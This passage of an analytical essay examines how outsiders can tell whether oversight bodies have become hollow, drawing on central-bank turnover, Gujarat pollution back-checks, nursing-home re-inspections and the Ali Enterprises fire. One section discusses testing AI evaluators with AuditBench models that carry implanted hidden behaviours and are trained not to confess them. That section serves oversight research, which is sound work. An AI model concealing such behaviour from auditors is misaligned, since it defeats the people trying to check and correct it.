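The next step is to ask whether the organisation is held back by member governments that don't want it to act, or by a lack of staff or skills. More money won't make unwilling governments let it act, and a new political agreement won't make up for missing staff or skills. The same question arises for a regulator such as the Minerals Management Service, whose political superiors mostly wanted more drilling.

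Gray warns that none of the four states indicates whether an organisation is doing its job well. A very active one may produce work that has little effect, and a stagnant one may be preserving legal powers and experience that governments will need later. CARICOM still regularly holds meetings and issues plans and communiqués, but its secretariat has no meaningful enforcement powers, and governments often send delegates who cannot commit them to anything.

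Comparing a body with its own past reveals no decline if the body has lacked the capacity to oversee since its founding, because its baseline is low. Gray partly allows for this by treating activity that stays flat at a low level as stagnation, but deciding what counts as low requires a standard from outside the body's own history. The method would also miss cases where an industry has outgrown its overseer.

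#### When checking becomes a ritual

Even an inspection held on schedule may reveal very little. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Power examined the growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power traced this growth to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver.

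This kind of ritual can develop without bad faith. To make its work auditable, an organisation writes down its procedures and keeps records showing that staff followed them. The auditor then checks the records and the system of internal control, which is much easier than checking the work itself. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to avoid close inspection, but if Power is right, they may welcome frequent inspection as long as it covers only the paperwork.

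Checking a firm's control systems rather than its work is sometimes sensible, because no inspector can watch every weld, and a good internal control catches faults that a yearly visit would miss. Power's argument covers practices as different as financial and teaching audits, and it may fit some much better than others. An outsider can look in an overseer's published reports for signs that inspectors examined the work itself, such as descriptions of the samples they took and the faults they found. If the reports record only that a firm has a procedure, the inspectors may not know whether it works.

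### Eight signs and their innocent explanations

The table lists eight signs that an outsider might notice. The last column describes how easily the body, or the government above it, could keep the body looking healthy as its capacity declined.

| Sign | Part of capacity it mainly bears on | Innocent explanation | How easily someone can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting or rapidly changing leaders | Willingness, or authority if a board loses its quorum | Slow confirmation, illness or an ordinary change of government | Easily, by appointing a loyal permanent head |
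| Loss of specialists | Understanding | Retirement, or work that no longer needs the skill | Fairly easily, because new recruits keep the headcount steady |
| More work per inspector | Resources | Better tools, or a focus on the riskiest sites | Fairly easily, because shorter visits keep the number of inspections up |
| Reports that stop or arrive late | Resources or willingness | A new format, a lawsuit or a temporary backlog | Very easily, by publishing a thin report on time |
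| Dependence on company-supplied data | Access and understanding | Firms hold most of the records in any industry | Fairly easily, by adding a token independent check |
| Findings without consequences | Willingness and effect | Firms correct faults without needing a penalty | With difficulty, if later inspections or accidents reveal the same fault |
| Staff leaving for the industry | Willingness and understanding | Few other employers need the skill | With difficulty for senior officials, whose new jobs attract attention |
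| Repeated renaming | None directly | A real change of mission | Very easily, by keeping the old name |

Researchers have measured leadership changes across many countries and decades, but the evidence for most of the other signs comes from case histories that investigators usually wrote after something had gone wrong. These can show that a sign was present before a failure, but not how many working bodies had the same sign and never failed. Without that comparison, nobody can calculate a reliable likelihood ratio.

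### Leaders, and the gap between law and practice

The best evidence on leadership comes from central banks. They mainly make policy rather than oversee others, but like oversight bodies they have a legal mandate that a government may find inconvenient, in their case to keep prices stable. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries on 16 features, such as who could dismiss the governor and who prevailed in a dispute over policy. It then compared the laws with how often governors changed between 1950 and 1989.

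In Argentina, the law gave the central bank governor a four-year term, but by tradition governors offered to resign whenever the government, or just the finance minister, changed. They lasted about a year on average. Across all the countries, scores for legal independence had essentially no correlation with governor turnover. Industrial and developing countries had almost identical median scores, at about a third of the maximum, yet more than half of the developing countries changed governors more often than any industrial country did.

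Cukierman and colleagues suggested that turnover of central bank governors becomes a warning sign above a threshold of 0.2 to 0.25 changes a year, or an average tenure of four to five years. Elections in most countries are at least four years apart, so a governor who expects to leave sooner has little reason to resist the government or plan beyond the next election. They did not treat low turnover as proof of independence, because a governor may keep the job by obeying the government. They thought this was probably the case in countries with exceptionally low turnover, such as Iceland, where the governor changed once in 29 years.

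Turnover is a less certain predictor of how well a central bank does its job. Cukierman and colleagues found that frequent changes of governor went with higher inflation in developing countries, while stronger legal independence went with lower inflation only in industrial ones. But governments may also dismiss governors because inflation is already high. VoxEU's *Central bank independence and transparency* reported a weak or non-existent relationship between inflation and independence in the 1980s and a later period, whether independence was measured by a legal index or by turnover. *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On* (Voigt, Gutmann and Feld, 2014) cites a statistical review of the whole literature that did find lower inflation where central banks were more independent.

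A government can also gain control of a central bank without shortening anyone's term, by appointing a loyal governor. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) studied 317 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They judged how political each one was from the appointee's biography, international press coverage and a survey answered by 262 economists. Central bank laws became much more protective over those years, but appointments did not become more independent. Where central banks gained control of monetary policy, legal reforms meant to shield governors from politics were associated with more political appointments.

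Ioannidou and colleagues suspect that politicians who lose one means of control look for another. The pattern was weaker where outsiders constrained the government, as when a country was joining the European Union or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund. Inflation was lower and sovereign debt crises were fewer under more independent governors, though the researchers caution that political appointments may be a response to economic trouble instead of its cause. Investors also seem to treat appointments as informative, since a government's bonds rose slightly in the days around the announcement of a more independent governor. A new leader's previous jobs and ties to the government may therefore reveal more than the length of the term.

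#### Courts and regulators

Research on courts has found a similar gap between written and actual independence. *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (Feld and Voigt, 2003) compared the two in 57 countries and found that only actual independence was associated with faster economic growth.

Voigt and colleagues repeated the work with newer data and more countries. Their measure of actual independence covers each country's highest court and has eight parts, based on events between 1970 and 2010. These include how long judges really served, whether anyone removed a judge early, whether the number of judges changed, whether pay and the court's budget kept up, and whether other branches of government carried out the court's rulings. Outsiders can check most of these, and several would work equally well for a regulator. The correlation between written and actual independence was −0.01, so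 a court's legal protections did not help predict how independent it was in practice.

The measure can give a high score to a court that a dictator has filled with friends, because he would have no reason to dismiss them, cut their pay or ignore their rulings. Voigt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that it also affects turnover figures for central bank governors. Signs of pressure appear only when somebody resists, so they may disappear once a government has complete control.

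A regulator's formal independence is sometimes a useful guide to its actual independence. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used the appointments of chief executives to estimate how independent Western European regulators actually were, and found that formal independence was an important influence. Voigt and colleagues also cite earlier work on competition authorities that found little difference between formal and actual independence. Statutory protection is probably more effective in countries where governments generally obey the law. Shipton points out that even there, a government can weaken a nominally independent regulator through tied funding or by deciding whether to reappoint its leaders.

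None of this research directly measures the effect of acting leaders, such as those who ran the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for about a year and a half. It is reasonable to expect a similar problem, since a temporary head may be easy to replace and has little time to see a difficult case through. But some acting heads are experienced deputies who run an agency well while a legislature argues over a successor. Short vacancies are ordinary, but a series of them, or one that lasts much longer than the usual appointment process, needs explaining.

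### Reading the other signs

A staff total can hide the loss of specialists. If ten engineers with twenty years' experience leave and ten graduates replace them, the headcount stays the same. Outsiders can look instead at how long technical posts stay vacant, who signs the technical reports, and whether the body still publishes work that requires specialist skill. A regulator may also need fewer specialists of a particular kind because it has changed its methods, in which case it should be able to say who now does the work.

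An outsider measuring the workload per inspector needs figures from both the industry and the overseer. *Regulatory Monitors* notes that the number of American offshore energy inspectors doubled after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, but the effect depends on how many installations they cover and how complicated those have become. Shipton adds that governments often give regulators new duties without matching funds, so each inspector's workload can rise without any budget cut. Better tools can offset the increase, but they probably haven't if the average visit has become much shorter and inspectors record fewer faults on each one.

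The content of an oversight body's reports is a more useful warning sign than their timing. Missing or late reports are easy to notice, but they may have an ordinary explanation, such as a new director who wants a different format or a lawsuit that prevents publication. An outsider can compare several years of reports to see whether the later ones still name firms, describe specific faults and follow up earlier recommendations. A body could publish on schedule for years while gradually dropping all of these.

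Every overseer uses some company data, so relying on it is a warning sign only when nobody checks it against another source, as happened with Madoff's share records. Outsiders can ask where each figure in an overseer's important conclusions came from. If the overseer cannot name a source that the company does not control, it may be repeating the company's account.

Tracking individual faults over time is a better way to tell whether findings have consequences than counting fines, because a good inspector may persuade a firm to fix a fault on the spot. If inspectors report the same fault at the same plant for three years running, they have enough access and understanding to find it, so the body must be either unwilling to press for a fix or unable to get one. A body that is weak by design, such as an ombudsman, may produce the same pattern.

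Inspectors who leave to join the industry take their expertise with them, and those who stay may hope for similar jobs. But a nuclear engineer has few possible employers, and movement in both directions can keep a regulator's knowledge current. The number of moves is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the usual rate in the profession or the rate ten years earlier. Moves are more troubling when they follow decisions that favoured the new employer, though those decisions may have been correct.

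Renaming is the weakest of the eight signs because a new name can also accompany a new mission. Gray found that zombie organisations often changed their names to try to renew themselves. Central American integration schemes have had three names with little change in membership or mandate, and cooperation in Central Asia went through five versions in about twenty years. But the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which had administered American aid after the Second World War, took on data collection, country reviews and policy coordination when it became the OECD in 1961.

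A change of name can also make it harder to compare an oversight body with its own past, because its statistics may start again from zero and old reports may disappear from its website. An outsider who sees a new name should therefore find out which staff, powers and unfinished cases the body kept, and whether its figures can still be compared with those from earlier years.

### Combinations that justify closer investigation

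Several signs together are stronger evidence than one only if they have separate causes. Suppose each of three signs is twice as likely to appear in a hollow body as in a working one. If the signs are independent, seeing all three multiplies the odds that a body is hollow by eight, which raises a 20% probability to about 67%. But if one pay freeze drove out the specialists, left more work for each remaining inspector and delayed the annual report, the three signs are closer to a single piece of evidence, which would raise the probability only to about 33%.

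The most useful combination of signs is probably a fall in findings without a fall in harm. If an inspectorate records half as many serious faults as it did five years ago because the industry has become safer, accidents, insurance claims and complaints from workers should fall too. If they stay level or rise, and firms have not become better at reporting them, the inspectorate is probably missing more faults. This comparison is hard to manipulate because several of the figures come from organisations that neither the overseer nor the industry controls.

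A second combination of signs points to a loss of understanding. An overseer loses specialists and relies more on company data while the industry adopts unfamiliar technology. Each change is common on its own, but together they suggest that the overseer has lost people who could have questioned the companies' account when it most needed them. The FAA's supervision of Boeing had several of these features before the 737 MAX crashes.

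An oversight body warrants investigation when it repeatedly finds problems that go uncorrected and officials who handled those cases go to work for the firms concerned. This does not prove capture, but it gives an investigator specific files to read. Rapid leadership turnover also warrants investigation when it follows decisions that the government or the industry disliked and legally required outputs stop at about the same time.

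A late report, a new name or a short period under an acting head is not enough to show that a body has lost the capacity to oversee. Even all three together are not enough if they follow an ordinary reorganisation. A rising activity count cited in response to such concerns also deserves little weight, unless there is evidence that inspectors found serious faults and firms corrected them.

Even a good set of signs will produce many false alarms. Suppose a legislature supervises 100 oversight bodies, of which 20 are hollow, and investigates any that show one of these combinations. If 60% of the hollow bodies and 15% of the working ones show one, the legislature will investigate 12 of each. That is a good use of its time, since half of the bodies it examines will be hollow, compared with a fifth if it chose at random. But if it announced that all 24 were hollow, it would be wrong about half,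 and it would miss the eight hollow bodies that looked normal from outside.

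## Testing whether an overseer can still find problems

Suppose a legislature picks out 24 oversight bodies by their warning signs and expects half of them to be hollow. To find out which half, it can have someone plant a fault that each body should find, or re-examine a site that the body has already passed. The legislature can learn more from these tests than from reading more of the bodies' reports, which may not help because the bodies wrote them.

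### What a missed fault is worth

A tester who plants a fault knows it is there, so if the inspectorate fails to find it, good compliance by the regulated firms cannot be the explanation. An outsider who sees only that an inspectorate has reported no problems cannot rule that explanation out.

Suppose again that a working body finds 60% of serious faults and a hollow one finds 5%. The working body then misses a planted fault 40% of the time and the hollow one 95% of the time, so a miss is about 2.4 times as likely if the body is hollow (the likelihood ratio). The table starts from a 20% probability that the body is hollow.

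| Result | Chance if the body works | Chance if it is hollow | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fault, missed | 40% | 95% | 37% |
| Two faults, both missed | 16% | 90% | 59% |
| Three faults, all missed | 6.4% | 86% | 77% |
| One fault, found | 60% | 5% | 2% |

A single miss raises the probability that a body is hollow almost as much as ten silent years did in the earlier calculation. After three misses, there is still nearly a one in four chance that the body works. For one of the 24 bodies that the legislature picked out, three misses would raise the probability that it is hollow from 50% to about 93%. A success is more informative than a miss, because a working body is 12 times as likely as a hollow one to find the fault.

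These figures depend on how hard the fault is to find. If a working body would find only 30% of faults as obscure as the one the tester chose, a miss has a likelihood ratio of less than 1.4, which is very weak evidence. As with warning signs, three misses count for little more than one if they share a cause, such as one inspector's bad week.

### Re-measuring pollution in Gujarat

A tester does not always need to plant anything. Someone can repeat an inspector's measurement and compare the two results.

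In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The system looks strict on paper. Auditors need technical qualifications and must renew their certification every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose certification.

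*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator. The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private audit firm. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and randomly assigned an auditor to each of those. A central pool paid these auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, while plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

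Late in the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at some plants under the old system. The auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

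Readings can cluster just below a limit for innocent reasons. Plants may clean up only as much as the law requires, or the regulator may have set a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. In either case the back-checks would also have clustered below the limit, and they did not.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, so a lack of understanding does not explain the false reports. The old system gave them a reason to please the client and often paid less than an honest audit would cost. Of the six parts of capacity, the auditors lacked willingness and resources.

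Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. More accurate audits probably affected the dirtiest plants most because the regulator was more likely to threaten or impose severe penalties on them. It warned plants of closure or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of its responses to readings less than one and a half times the limit.

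Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment cannot show how much the back-checks achieved on their own. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the pay change mattered, but the experiment had no randomised comparison for it. The back-checks are easier to interpret as a diagnosis of the old system. The regulator, auditors and factories had all said beforehand that the audits were unreliable, and the back-checks measured how unreliable they were.

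### Second inspections of nursing homes

American nursing homes have a longer record of comparative inspection, in which a second team independently inspects a site soon after the first to see what the first missed. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) relies on state inspectorates to check homes against about 200 federal standards, and federal inspectors then re-inspect a few of those homes.

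CMS gradually made the two visits easier to compare. It asked for the second visit to take place 10 to 30 working days after the first, with a team of the same size and a sample that included at least half of the same residents. When only the federal team recorded a problem, it had to decide whether the state team should have caught it on the evidence then available. For example, a problem affecting a resident who had moved in since the first visit would not count against the state.

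*Nursing Homes* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, analysed 976 re-inspections from fiscal years 2002 to 2007. About 15% found that the state team had missed at least one serious deficiency, meaning one that had harmed residents or put them at immediate risk of death or serious injury. About 70% found that the state team had missed a less serious deficiency that could cause more than minimal harm. The state teams most often missed failures of basic care, such as poor nutrition or pressure sores.

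The 15% figure is the share of all re-inspected homes where state inspectors missed a serious problem. Because that total includes homes that had no serious problem, the figure understates how often inspectors missed one that was there. If 30 out of 100 re-inspected homes had a serious problem and the state team missed it in 15, inspectors would have failed in half of the homes that had one, but the rate would still be 15%. GAO also warned against applying its results to all state inspections, because federal offices did not choose the homes at random.

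Re-inspections found missed serious deficiencies at least a quarter of the time in nine states and never in seven others, but many states had very few re-inspections. Wyoming's rate of 33%, among the highest, came from four of twelve re-inspections. A state whose inspectors matched the national average would have about an 8% chance of doing at least that badly, so a few of the fifty states probably would by chance. In fiscal 2008, three more re-inspections in Wyoming found no missed serious deficiencies, which lowered its rate to 27%.

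GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2010) reports that 12.3% of re-inspections nationwide in fiscal 2008 found a missed serious deficiency, and 74.8% found a missed lower-level one. The rate for serious deficiencies had fluctuated between 11.1% and 17.5% since 2002, so GAO considered the longer trend unclear.

More recent federal scores reveal less about missed problems. For fiscal 2024, CMS excluded comparative inspections from its main measure of how well states inspect and used another federal check, the focused concern survey. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2024 (FY24) State Performance Standards System (SPSS) Findings* (2025) reports that 50 of 52 inspectorates, including Puerto Rico's and the District of Columbia's, passed on this measure. Only 14 fully met the requirement to inspect every home at least once every 15.9 months. Nearly all the states may inspect well when they do visit, or the quality measure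 may be too easy to pass. Comparative inspections could help show which is true. McKnight's, a trade publication, reported that CMS later reintroduced an updated measure based on them.

### Planted faults and undercover checks

A tester who plants ten faults at a site can calculate directly what share of them the inspectors find. A second inspection can't establish how many faults the first team should have found, because the second team may miss some too. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme, published by Rahman in 2012, in which an employer randomly changes something that a monitor ought to notice and checks whether the monitor reports it. They thought back-checks were a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution there already varies somewhat at random.

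A planted fault can also help distinguish a lack of understanding from unwillingness, because the tester can explain the fault afterwards and see whether officials act. If an inspectorate misses a deliberate error in a boiler's safety records, the tester could send it a letter describing the error in plain terms. Inspectors who ignore the letter may be unwilling to act, or too overworked to have read it. The Securities and Exchange Commission in effect failed both stages with Madoff, because it did not uncover his fraud itself or stop it after Markopolos explained that fraud was likely.

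In a covert check, the overseer believes it is doing ordinary work. The back-checks on the old system in Gujarat were covert in this sense because nobody had told the auditors that someone might re-measure pollution at those plants. The results also did not go to the regulator or affect anyone's pay, so the auditors had no reason to be more careful than usual. The gap between 7% and 59% is therefore good evidence of how they normally worked.

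GAO noted that state nursing home inspectors in the United States may be more attentive when federal inspectors are present. Four-fifths of the federal checks in its 2008 analysis were observations, in which federal inspectors accompanied a state team and graded its work. Federal inspectors observed Wyoming's teams 18 times and never graded them below satisfactory for investigating or for deciding what counted as a deficiency. South Dakota's teams also never scored below satisfactory on either, but re-inspections found missed serious deficiencies equally often in both states.

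Undercover checks take inspectors' time away from real cases and may make them more suspicious of genuine complaints. The planted fault must also be harmless, which rules out many of the faults that matter most, such as a damaged reactor pipe. The tester can sometimes plant evidence of a dangerous fault instead, such as an abnormal reading in a set of training records, but this tests only whether inspectors read the records well.

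### How a test can mislead

An oversight body that knows when a test is coming can prepare by sending its best inspectors and giving them extra time. Random timing makes that much harder. Any case could be a test, so the body has to do all of them well. In Gujarat's new system, auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a back-check, but not which readings the colleges would choose.

Nursing home inspectors also use unpredictable timing. States must start at least 10% of standard inspections at night, early in the morning, at weekends or on holidays. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS Should Take Further Action To Address States With Poor Performance* (2022) explained that this makes inspectors more likely to see the conditions residents usually experience.

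Tests also tend to cover faults that somebody already knows about. A body could find every planted fault and still miss a new kind of danger. Testers can vary the faults, base some on recent failures in other countries or industries, and ask outside specialists to design others. A comparative inspection is less restricted, because the second team can record anything it finds, but it may miss the same problems as the first.

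The overlap between two inspections gives a rough estimate of how many faults both teams missed. Suppose each team finds 60 faults, and 36 of them are the same. If the teams worked independently and every fault was equally easy to find, the estimated total is 60 × 60 ÷ 36, or 100. Together they found 84, so about 16 remain. If there were another 50 faults of a kind that neither team could recognise, the teams' results and the estimate would stay the same. The second team should therefore include people with different training from the first.

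A few misses may also be bad luck, as they may have been in Wyoming, where the numbers were small. More tests make bad luck a less likely explanation. With ten independent planted faults, a working body has only about a 1% chance of finding two or fewer, while a hollow one has about a 99% chance. The tester should choose the pass mark before seeing the results, so that neither critics nor supporters can set it to get the verdict they want.

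An agency that tests an overseer may have lost its own capacity to oversee. GAO found that CMS did not know that many comparative inspections were missing from its database. Headquarters officials were unfamiliar with the data, so questions about it often had to go to regional staff. CMS's Denver office, which covered both Wyoming and South Dakota, rated state teams below satisfactory at deciding what counted as a deficiency in only one of 140 observations. The next most lenient office did so in about one in 30. The clean records in those two states may therefore partly reflect generous grading, as well as inspectors behaving better when watched. GAO reported in 2015 that CMS still had no effective way to monitor whether changes to state inspections were weakening oversight.

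Testers can become too close to the people they test. Duflo and colleagues warned that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the Gujarat system ran for longer than two years. Rotating the testers would make collusion harder, as would having a separate organisation repeat a small sample of their work. GAO uncovered the problems at CMS mostly by analysing records and interviewing officials.

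Publishing test results lets outsiders notice when the tests stop, shrink or become suspiciously easy. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that CMS circulate its reviews of state inspection agencies more widely, and CMS replied that its existing practice was enough. Testers can withhold the details of a planted fault while it is still in use, because outsiders could learn most of what they need from the number of tests, the detection rate and the types of fault.

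Publishing the results may still change nothing if nobody acts on them. The inspector general found that 28 of 52 state inspectorates had failed the same performance measure in at least three of the four years from 2015 to 2018, usually a measure of whether inspections were timely. CMS usually required a plan for improvement, but 10% of the plans were missing from its files and many others lacked detail. CMS had never ended an agreement with a state inspectorate. Its officials said they had few practical options in some states, and it is hard to see who could have replaced an inspectorate at short notice.

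### Testing an AI evaluator

An AI evaluator, such as a government institute or an outside auditor, examines AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The equivalent of a planted fault is a research model deliberately trained to have a hidden flaw and kept from the public. A tester would give the evaluator this model with the same time, access and instructions as in an ordinary evaluation, then check whether the final report identified the flaw.

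*AuditBench* (2026) introduced 56 language models suitable for such a test. The models have implanted hidden behaviours, some subtle and some obvious, and were trained not to confess to them. The researchers used them to compare tools for alignment auditing, which looks for hidden aims or unwanted behaviour, by giving an AI agent different sets of tools and measuring how often it succeeded with each.

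The agent did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The most effective ones used other AI models to write a wide variety of prompts for the model being investigated. Tools that examine a model's internal workings sometimes helped. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models that learned it from artificially written documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and better training against detection made the task harder still. An evaluator's score on a few such models would therefore mean little without a description of how hard they were to audit.

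In *AuditBench*, some tools that worked well on their own did not improve the automated investigator's results when it used them in an investigation. An evaluator could likewise have excellent tools and still miss a flaw because its staff used them badly or misread the output. A useful test must therefore cover the whole evaluation, from the first experiment to the written conclusion. *AuditBench* did not test institutions, so its results do not show how often any government institute or audit firm would miss a hidden flaw. The researchers released the models, so evaluators can practise on them, but a surprise test would need new ones.

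The test should also include models with no planted flaw. An evaluator that called every model dangerous would catch every planted flaw, but its warnings would be useless. One that flagged nine of ten models with planted flaws and eight of ten without them would barely distinguish between the two groups. A model with no planted flaw may still have a real one that nobody knew about, so the tester should check any alarm before counting it as false.

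Even a perfect score would leave some parts of capacity untested. The tester hands over the research model, whereas in an ordinary evaluation a company may limit the evaluator's access. Reporting a flaw in a research model also takes little willingness, because it offends nobody and delays no product. A company could help by submitting the research model as one of its own forthcoming products, without telling the evaluator's staff that it was a test. The tester could then see whether the staff reported the flaw to a company with money at stake, and whether anyone tried to stop the release.

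Implanted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise by accident in training. Comparative inspection avoids this problem, because two evaluators can independently examine the same real model before its release. It would work better for AI models than for nursing homes, where conditions may change between visits. If the developer keeps an exact copy of the model and the system around it, both evaluators can repeat the experiment on that copy to check whether a flaw that only one of them found was there all along.

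## Whether an empty overseer is worse than none

A weak overseer is not always better than none. Suppose an inspectorate misses nearly every fault that testers plant, and everyone now accepts that it is hollow. Rebuilding it would take money and perhaps years, so the legislature may be tempted to leave it as it is, assuming that even a weak inspectorate must be better than having none.

### The false-assurance argument

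When an oversight body exists, people assume that someone is checking, so they take fewer precautions and press less hard for reform. If the body is hollow, they don't have the protection they are counting on, and they are in more danger than if they knew there was no overseer.

Each step can fail. Some people have never heard of the body, and others already know it is useless. Some have no precautions to relax. An airline passenger, for example, cannot inspect flight-control software whether or not a regulator exists. The conclusion also holds only if relaxing precautions does more harm than the hollow body still prevents. Even the boiler inspectors who never learned the new designs stopped about 6% of breaches.

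Carpenter and Moss offer some support for the claim about reform. They note that a regulator's existence gives an industry legitimacy, because firms can point to the regulator when they are criticized. Olney expected the railroads to benefit in this way. This account of how firms argue is plausible, but it is not evidence of how often the argument succeeds.

### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Three weeks earlier the Italian company RINA had certified that the factory met SA8000, a labour and safety standard written by the non-profit Social Accountability International.

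According to the *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* by Clean Clothes Campaign, which campaigned for the victims' families, several organisations stood between the standard and the factory. Social Accountability International did not inspect factories. A related organisation accredited certifiers, including RINA. RINA never visited Ali Enterprises and subcontracted the audit to RI&CA, which had no accreditation of its own.

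A federal report on the fire found that the factory had no fire alarms and that the two exits on the second floor were permanently locked. Grilles covered the windows. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly, and the fire blocked the stairs. One worker told Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers were put up only on days when auditors visited.

RINA (2018) maintained that the factory had met the standard at the time of the audit and that conditions had changed in the two months before the fire. Someone could have locked doors or removed equipment in that time, but the owners are less likely to have added a mezzanine. RINA said it could not release the audit report for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot compare its findings with the building.

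The cause of the fire is still unsettled, but workers needed alarms and open exits whether it was arson or an accident. A Pakistani court sentenced two men to death in 2020 for starting the fire, but the Supreme Court acquitted them in June 2026, giving them the benefit of the doubt (Dawn, *SC acquits 2 MQM workers in Baldia factory fire case*, 2026). The Supreme Court later rejected the provincial government's request to review the acquittals (Abbasi, *SC dismisses Sindh govt's review pleas in Baldia factory fire case*, 2026).

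#### Who relied on the certificate

The factory's main customer, the German discount retailer KiK, said it had relied on audits. In a statement carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK said an independent company had audited the factory four times, until no fire-safety findings remained, and the factory had then obtained the "ambitious" SA8000 certificate. KiK said it had placed its orders "in doubtlessness and good faith".

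KiK had an obvious interest in saying so after the fire. RINA also issued the certificate only 22 days before the fire, so the certificate can hardly have persuaded KiK to become the factory's main customer. If false assurance influenced KiK, it probably came from the earlier audits, the last of which took place in December 2011.

Certificates seem to affect where buyers place orders. Type Investigations' *The factory oversight industry protects profits not people* (2020) described an SA8000 certificate as "a near guarantee for orders". But this does not show that buyers would otherwise have checked the fire exits themselves. Without certificates, a retailer might have sent its own engineers, or it might have bought the cheapest jeans without inspecting the factory.

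An article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* claims that neither KiK nor the owners had an incentive to improve safety, because the factory was already certified. But certification could also encourage safety if auditors reliably refused dangerous factories, since an owner who wanted orders would have to fix the exits before the audit. Researchers could test the claim by comparing how much buyers spend on checking a supplier before and after it obtains a certificate, and whether that spending changes in the same way for similar suppliers that never obtain one. The Ali Enterprises case has no such comparison, so it is good evidence that a buyer said it relied on audits but much weaker evidence that this reliance made the factory more dangerous.

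The workers were probably the least reassured. Survivors recalled that they had to lie to auditors about working conditions or be fired. They knew more about the factory than KiK did but had far less power to change it. False assurance can therefore harm people who were never deceived, by reassuring those who could have protected them.

#### Who was liable

A certificate might at least make someone answerable when it turns out to be wrong. After the fire, though, Social Accountability International and its accrediting partner described RINA as "solely responsible for decisions at that facility", while RINA blamed the government for not following up inspections.

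Victims' families and campaign groups complained about RINA to Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The OECD records that RINA denied breaching the guidelines, took part in mediation and then refused to sign the resulting settlement. The office recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture "without any implication in terms of liability" (Italian National Contact Point, *Italy*, 2020).

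KiK, the buyer that had relied on the audits, paid the families $1 million in emergency relief and agreed in 2016, after a long public campaign, to fund a further $5.15 million in compensation. The company that issued the certificate had not agreed to pay them anything.

*RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*, a 2016 report by ECCHR, a legal group working with the families, argues that certificates create a lot of trust while exposing the certifier to almost no legal risk. It adds that audits let brands appear unaware of problems and weaken the demand for binding law. The first point fits what happened to RINA up to 2020, although Italian prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation. The point about binding law is harder to assess, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without the audits.

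### What a dormant body preserves

A hollow body may be worth keeping because institutions are easier to close than to recreate. Gray points out that an organisation with minimal operations can preserve legal authority, institutional memory and the means of coordination at relatively low cost, so governments can reactivate it when political conditions change. A dormant regulator may also hold decades of inspection records, along with rights of entry that the industry would oppose if a legislature had to pass them again.

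Gray's example is the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), which the United States created in 1948 to coordinate the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for rebuilding Europe. At first the members met often to allocate the money and monitor each country's recovery. In the mid to late 1950s, the aid was ending and OEEC talks on a European free trade area failed. The members kept meeting but produced less and less. A reviewer in 1958 could reasonably have recommended closing the organisation. But its members used those meetings to negotiate a new role, and in 1961 they remade it as the OECD.

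The OEEC's recovery gives only limited support for keeping a regulator that can no longer oversee. The OEEC had run out of work because its original job was nearly finished, and nobody was taking extra risks because they believed it was protecting them. Its members also wanted to keep cooperating. The members of the West Indian Federation, which joined ten Caribbean territories in 1958, lacked that commitment. Jamaica withdrew in 1961, Trinidad and Tobago soon followed, and the Federation had collapsed by 1962.

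The Merit Systems Protection Board is a closer comparison, because it was an oversight body with people waiting for its decisions. Its remaining staff and case files let it recover once it regained a quorum, whereas a replacement tribunal would first have needed a statute, staff and rules of procedure.

Abolishing an oversight body can also do less damage than opponents fear, because other institutions may take over its work. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) examines 26 major international organisations that governments terminated. Other institutions fully replaced nine and took over some of the functions and assets of another 12, while five disappeared entirely. But these organisations had coordinated many countries, so their closure was likely to leave gaps that governments wanted to fill. A government that has spent years depriving a regulator of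 resources may be content to leave its work undone.

### Reliance and revival

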